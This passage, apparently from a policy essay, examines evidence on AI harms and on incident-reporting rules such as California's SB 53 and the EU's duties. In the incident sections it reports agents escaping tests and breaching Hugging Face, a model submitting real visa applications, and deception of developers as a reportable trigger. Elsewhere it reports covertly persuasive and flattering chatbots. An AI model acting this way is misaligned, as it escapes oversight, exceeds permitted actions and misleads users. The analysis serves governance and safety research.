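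This gain deserves the same scrutiny as the losses. On the five-question immediate test, the AI group's advantage was about a third of a question. The students attended one selective college and worked in a supervised room. Most AI users asked for explanations or other help. The advantage seemed to fade for the 9% who mainly had AI do the writing, but they were probably fewer than ten students.

Study time may explain much of the disagreement between Contractor and Reyes and the ALEKS study. Both of Contractor and Reyes' groups studied for about the same time, so AI could help students use that time better. Students at home can finish early, and the ALEKS records suggest that many do. AI might therefore teach people more per minute while leading them to study for fewer minutes. A school could get the benefit without the loss by fixing the study time, while a ban on AI would prevent the loss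 but also give up the benefit.

The effect may also depend on what people already know. In a trial that Contractor and Reyes cite, senior patent lawyers wrote better on their own after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. A firm that tested AI only on its senior staff might wrongly conclude that it was good for everyone's skills, including those of the trainees in the earlier example, who hand the hard parts of their work to a chatbot.

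Many claims about AI's benefits rest on a measure that does not fit the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time on paperwork. That result does not show that the summaries preserve what matters for the patient's care. Similarly, a student's better homework is not evidence of learning if she could use AI to do it.

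### Flattery and uniform ideas

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, but the episode didn't show how many of them became surer of something false. To find out, researchers could recruit people who hold a particular mistaken belief, randomly give them a flattering or a neutral chatbot, and check some weeks later whether they have become surer of it.

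Experiments on persuasion cannot answer this question, because they usually measure whether AI can change someone's mind, and flattery agrees with what the person already believes. Companies may also have less commercial reason to stop a chatbot from flattering people than from arguing with them, since people tend to dislike a chatbot that keeps arguing but may enjoy one that tells them they are right.

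One worry is that AI could improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more similar to one another than essays by students without it. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared the wording of short essays from one assignment. Writing might become more alike only when people rely on AI for most of it or ask AI what to write about. A better test would compare the range of ideas that many groups produce over several years.

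### Open and covert persuasion

AI is very good at changing people's minds in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI or a human tried to persuade each of 6,923 participants by text. AI moved opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

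AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and they felt as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. People's reports of how much AI has taught them are therefore weak evidence that they know more.

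Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the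 user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from no effect, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert campaign had a small, barely statistically significant effect.

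Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it seldom happened. The researchers chose a topic that fits easily into conversations about work and money, and added features to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the covert group never saw the message. Those who did usually saw only a few sentences. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who received at least one covert argument was about twice the average for the whole covert group, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

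The comparison was somewhat unfair because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times its average. That was still under a third of the open conversation's effect, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

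Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company might have more influence if it trained a model to be more persuasive or fed it biased sources. But even with only the instructions changed, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

The experiments tested different mechanisms, so a legislator who knew about only one of them might conclude either that a chatbot company could easily swing an election or that there is no danger at all. The 21-point effect came from open conversations, so it cannot support a rule against secretly biased chatbots. A political campaign that uses AI to talk openly with voters is a separate risk, and the 1-point effect of the covert campaign is little reassurance about it.

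Persuasion does not always degrade what people know. Changing someone's mind about basic income does not make her less well informed, and AI can persuade people out of errors. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But these were experiments, and the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use because people who believe a conspiracy theory may seldom ask a chatbot to talk them out of it.

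### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, alongside those concerning weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

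Developers have to evaluate their models, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. They must also keep gathering information after release. The Code does not prescribe a test of persuasion, and the choice of test could determine the result. A developer that used Hackenburg and colleagues' method would report that its model was more persuasive than a champion debater, while one that used Velez and colleagues' method would report a barely detectable effect.

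A sensible assessment would measure both how persuasive a model is and how often people have persuasive conversations with it. Developers can test persuasiveness before release, but they can hardly run an eight-week experiment on every new model. Usage data can help estimate how often such conversations happen. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Outsiders can also send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for sudden changes in the political slant of its answers, because a company cannot persuade people covertly without changing those answers.

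Manipulation is the only one of the five mechanisms that the Code names. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could decide to study whether its chatbot weakens students' skills, but the Code's list of four risks does not require it to.

### Shared sources and the arXiv cap

AI could damage shared sources of knowledge by drawing people away from them. When a programmer asks a question on a public site, others can find the answer later, whereas a chatbot's answer usually stays with the person who asked. To establish that knowledge was being lost, researchers would have to check whether new problems still receive good public answers. A fall in the number of posts would not prove a loss, because many questions repeat old ones.

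AI can also flood a source with submissions. Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026) announced the cap for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a "stopgap" while staff improve moderation and decide what to expect of authors who use AI. She reported that submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

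arXiv's staff had a long baseline of submission counts, which most people who worry about epistemic degradation lack. An earlier doubling of submissions took eight years, from 2016 to 2024. If growth had continued at that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,600 fewer than it did. AI is the obvious explanation for much of the difference, though some of the extra papers may be good research that AI helped people finish sooner.

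The figures show that moderators had far more work, but they don't show that scientists know less. There was also some evidence of other harm. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait "days or weeks" as a result. Gault (2026), who quotes him, also reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope." This evidence seems sufficient for a mild rule that arXiv can easily reverse, but it would be weak support for a law against writing papers with AI.

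Some scientists still consider the cap too strict. Avasthi (2026) argues that it limits science to what volunteers have time to check, when people working with AI and automated laboratories can now get results in days instead of months. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Her objection is strongest for a productive researcher who works alone, because the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns submitting.

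Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 2.8% over the previous two years. The author cap therefore did not reduce the total in its first month, and moderators had no fewer papers to handle.

The cap may have had an effect despite the rise, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The heaviest submitters may have sent fewer while many other people sent their first or second. One month is also too short to judge a trend, and a count of papers does not measure their quality. The staff could learn more from how many October papers came from people who used to exceed the limit, what share moderators rejected, and how long good papers waited. An older rule may also have reduced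 the cap's effect, because arXiv had limited people to three active submissions since 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, points out.

SocArXiv, a similar service for the social sciences, took a stricter temporary measure. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. Its director writes that the pause lasted about three months (Cohen, 2026), and he announced the new policy in March 2026.

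## Can a rule produce the missing evidence?

arXiv's staff knew that submissions had doubled because they had counted them for decades. Nobody keeps such records for most hypothesized harms, but a rule can make someone start. An evidence-producing rule is one whose main purpose is to reveal whether and how far a harm occurs. The AI rules of this kind now in force mostly concern sudden failures. They are much less suited to gradual harms such as market dilution, and they rarely create the comparison groups that researchers need to show that AI is the cause.

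### What each tool can reveal

Most of the 15 regulatory goals that Casper and colleagues propose concern documents. Developers would register their most advanced models and record what each model is for, how much computing power they use, how they keep their models secure and how they could shut them down. They would also assess the risks and explain how they plan to reduce them. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the government would see the full versions. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's, to encourage companies to take the work seriously.

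Other goals are independent risk assessments and government institutes that can run their own tests. After release, developers would report how people use their models, and marks on AI-generated content would help investigators trace it. Incident reports and whistleblower protections would reveal what goes wrong.

Pilots and staged introductions can create a comparison group, which none of the 15 goals does. In 1997, for example, Mexico launched a programme that paid poor rural families to send their children to school. In a sample of 506 villages, officials chose 320 at random to start in 1998 and enrolled the rest more than a year later, so researchers could measure how much the payments raised school attendance. Releasing a video generator region by region, as suggested earlier, would work the same way, although online content crosses borders more easily than a school grant does.

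| Tool | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That a harm can happen, and how | How common it is |
| Disclosure of tests | What a developer found before release | Dangers the developer did not test for |
| Access for outside researchers | Whether the developer's conclusions are sound | Effects on people who do not use the product |
| Monitoring after release | How use and harm change over time | What would have happened without AI |
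| Pilot | Whether a rule works on a small scale | Slow effects |
| Staged introduction | How much of a change the product or rule caused | Effects that spread to the comparison group |
| Expiry or review clause | Nothing by itself, but it sets a date for a decision | Anything nobody has studied by then |

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, California's main law for producing evidence about AI, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish basic facts about it on release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state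 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Under the law, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, the government checks that evidence, and legislators use the results to write later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California study that first recommended this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

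Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
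- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organization GovAI. This is unsurprising given the state's definition of a reportable incident, since no injuries were reported. GovAI notes that the public learned about this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the breached companies.

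Reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals every year starting in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much has been learned from the reports. Another state department must review every year how the law defines the models and developers it covers, but not how it defines an incident.

On November 18, 2026, the state proposed stricter rules. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. California therefore moved from gathering evidence to proposing restrictions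 in little more than a year, but much of the public evidence came from disclosures that SB 53 had not required.

### The EU's incident duties

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report an incident to a national authority, ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. They must report once it is reasonably likely that their system caused the incident, without waiting for proof. However, the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

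Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office instead. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody is required to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The authorities may therefore learn only what the company chose to investigate.

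### Reporting before anyone is hurt

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined both laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that most of their triggers apply only after harm has occurred. The exception it identifies is SB 53's trigger for models that deceive their developers.

This is a problem when the company that sees the danger cannot see the harm. A developer might discover that its model has helped someone design a biological weapon but have no idea what that person did next. A hospital might later treat the victims without knowing that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies should report before any harm is confirmed when three conditions hold:

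- there is little time to intervene
- severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single organization can see both the source of the danger and the resulting harm

They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox.

The condition about likelihood could undermine the proposal if companies applied it case by case, because the company estimating the probability would have little incentive to report. A fixed list of reportable events is better because a company would only have to establish that a listed event happened. Gomez and colleagues include such a list in their framework, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control. There would be more false alarms, but a confidential report about a harmless event does little damage. Gomez and colleagues tested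 their framework on only ten incidents and acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of them differently.

The US government has also begun to ask for earlier reports. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. None was processed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a disclosure process.

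### Why incident reports miss gradual harms

A breach or a death happens on a particular day, and investigators can trace what led to it. Readers' loss of trust in photographs has no such date to put in a report. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions", which continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end, so if they triggered reports at all, they would do so every day.

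Incident rules can also miss a harm made up of many small events. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Each image might fall below a severity threshold, although together they did enormous harm. EU rules address this problem by requiring banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

Even a complete set of incident reports would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how often someone reports the harm. Suppose reports double from 100 to 200 in a year, while AI use grows by 60% and the share of harms reported rises from one in ten to one in eight. The number of harms would have risen from 1,000 to 1,600, also by 60%, so the risk per use would not have changed.

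In a case study, researchers searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, so nearly all of that estimate comes from the other six, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. One company disclosure can therefore change the apparent size of a harm far more than a year of news reports.

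For gradual harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses rise far above normal. AI companies already have some of the necessary data. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. But this was a one-off, and other companies define such problems differently, so nobody can combine the figures or follow them over time.

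The same approach could work for the three harms discussed earlier, though much of the data would have to come from outside AI companies.

| Harm | What to measure regularly | What should prompt a closer study |
|---|---|---|
| Market dilution | Incomes of the same authors and illustrators, and AI's share of sales in their fields | Incomes fall faster in fields with more AI work |
| Lost trust | Belief in new sets of genuine and fake photographs | People believe fewer genuine photographs but no fewer fakes |
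| Lost skills | Workers' unaided test scores before and after they adopt AI | Scores fall most among the heaviest users |

A few large online bookshops could supply most of the sales figures, so authors need not report them. An alarm should lead to a study before any restriction, because a fall in income or trust may have nothing to do with AI.

### Evidence that companies keep secret

A rule that requires disclosure is less useful if the best evidence is secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data so METR could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)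 that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." When a UK parliamentary committee asked about them, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. She also described the redacted information as commercially sensitive, and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify.

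Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how many would be justified by safety alone. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have disagreed with METR's conclusions.

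METR's access was still valuable, because it led to criticisms that readers of Anthropic's own reports could not easily have made. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey it cited was weak evidence about overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

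One remedy is to let a government body inspect what the public cannot see. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe and justify the redaction where possible, and must keep the original for five years. But the law sets out no procedure for officials to read the original.

People may also fail to report things that are not secret. California's agencies must tell the state each year which high-risk automated systems they use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) says they reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before. The zero was weak evidence that agencies used no such systems, like a null result from a study with little power. Checking a random sample of agencies would have shown how far to trust it.

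### A trigger for the labelling bill

A legislature can decide in advance how evidence will change a rule, as in the if-then commitments proposed after the veto of SB 1047. Such a rule needs a measure, a trigger (the finding that makes the rule stricter or looser), a date, and a default in case nobody does the study. SB 53 has an annual review, but its findings don't automatically change what developers must do.

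For the bill to label AI-generated news images, the main doubt is now whether labels help. The legislature could pay for a pilot at news outlets that volunteer, which would avoid forcing anyone to publish a label before there is evidence for it. Each outlet would show labels to a random half of its regular online readers for a year. Researchers would then test both halves on new pictures. The bill could specify:

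- **Measure:** the share of genuine photographs that readers believe, and the share of false captions they believe.
- **Trigger:** labels become mandatory if they detectably increase belief in genuine photographs and do not detectably increase belief in false captions.
- **Date:** the researchers publish their results within 18 months, and the duty begins or lapses three months later.
- **Default:** if there is no adequate study by then, there is no duty.

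The bill should also state how sensitive the study must be. Suppose the legislature wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points in belief in genuine photographs. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers need about 2,100 readers in each half. An observed rise of about 1.2 points would then count as detectable.

The default determines who bears the burden of proof, so it affects who has a reason to obstruct the study. If the duty lapses without a study, outlets that dislike labels may refuse to take part, though researchers could get around them by recruiting readers to install a browser extension that adds labels to news sites. If the duty took effect without a study, its supporters would have little reason to pay for one. A default against the duty seems right here, because the evidence on labels so far is discouraging and the duty would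 burden speech. The opposite default could make more sense for a harm that might be sudden and permanent.

If labels became mandatory, the requirement could expire after five years unless a second study found that the labels still worked, since readers may learn to ignore them or learn that an unlabelled picture can still be false. Both studies would test the step on which the bill depends, though neither would measure trust across the whole country.

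### Small firms and free speech

Disclosure costs small firms the most relative to their revenue. A report that takes $20,000 worth of staff time uses 0.004% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $200,000. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork is a much lighter burden than a restriction, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of it, but this is a good answer only for large companies.

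SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, which leaves a gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite researchers in Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Large developers might not know about such an attack. A public reporting channel that victims could also use would help to fill this gap without requiring every small firm to write a safety framework.

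Free-speech law may limit what a government can make companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because they made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Requiring a company to report confidentially that a model escaped from a test should be easier to defend, since the report concerns a fact and not the company's opinion on a political controversy. Requiring companies to publish assessments of their own products' dangers falls somewhere between the two.

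Some companies also fear that disclosure will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. Their answer is convincing if the information is balanced, but incident reports record only harms. A regulator who relied on them alone would learn nothing about a product's benefits.

### Unread reports and temporary rules

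Reports may also have no effect because nobody acts on them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incidents that developers report, but it may ignore reports from the public, and SB 53 does not require it to investigate either kind of report. International aviation rules, by contrast, require an investigation of near-misses, without assigning blame. An AI law could require an official to publish a response to each serious report by a fixed date, with sensitive details removed.

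Expiry clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did expire after ten years. The law required a study of its effects, but researchers reported in 2004 that it was still too early to assess them definitively, partly because the ban exempted millions of weapons and magazines made before it took effect. An expiry date can force legislators to decide, but it cannot ensure that they will know more by then. A trigger helps because it ties renewal to a result and requires someone to plan the study at the start.

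People can also call for more study to avoid acting, but this is harder when a pilot leads directly to a decision. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Residents narrowly voted for the charge that September, and it became permanent in 2007. Cars are easy to count and drivers responded at once, so seven months was long enough. A trial of news labels would need longer, because readers may take months to learn what a label means.
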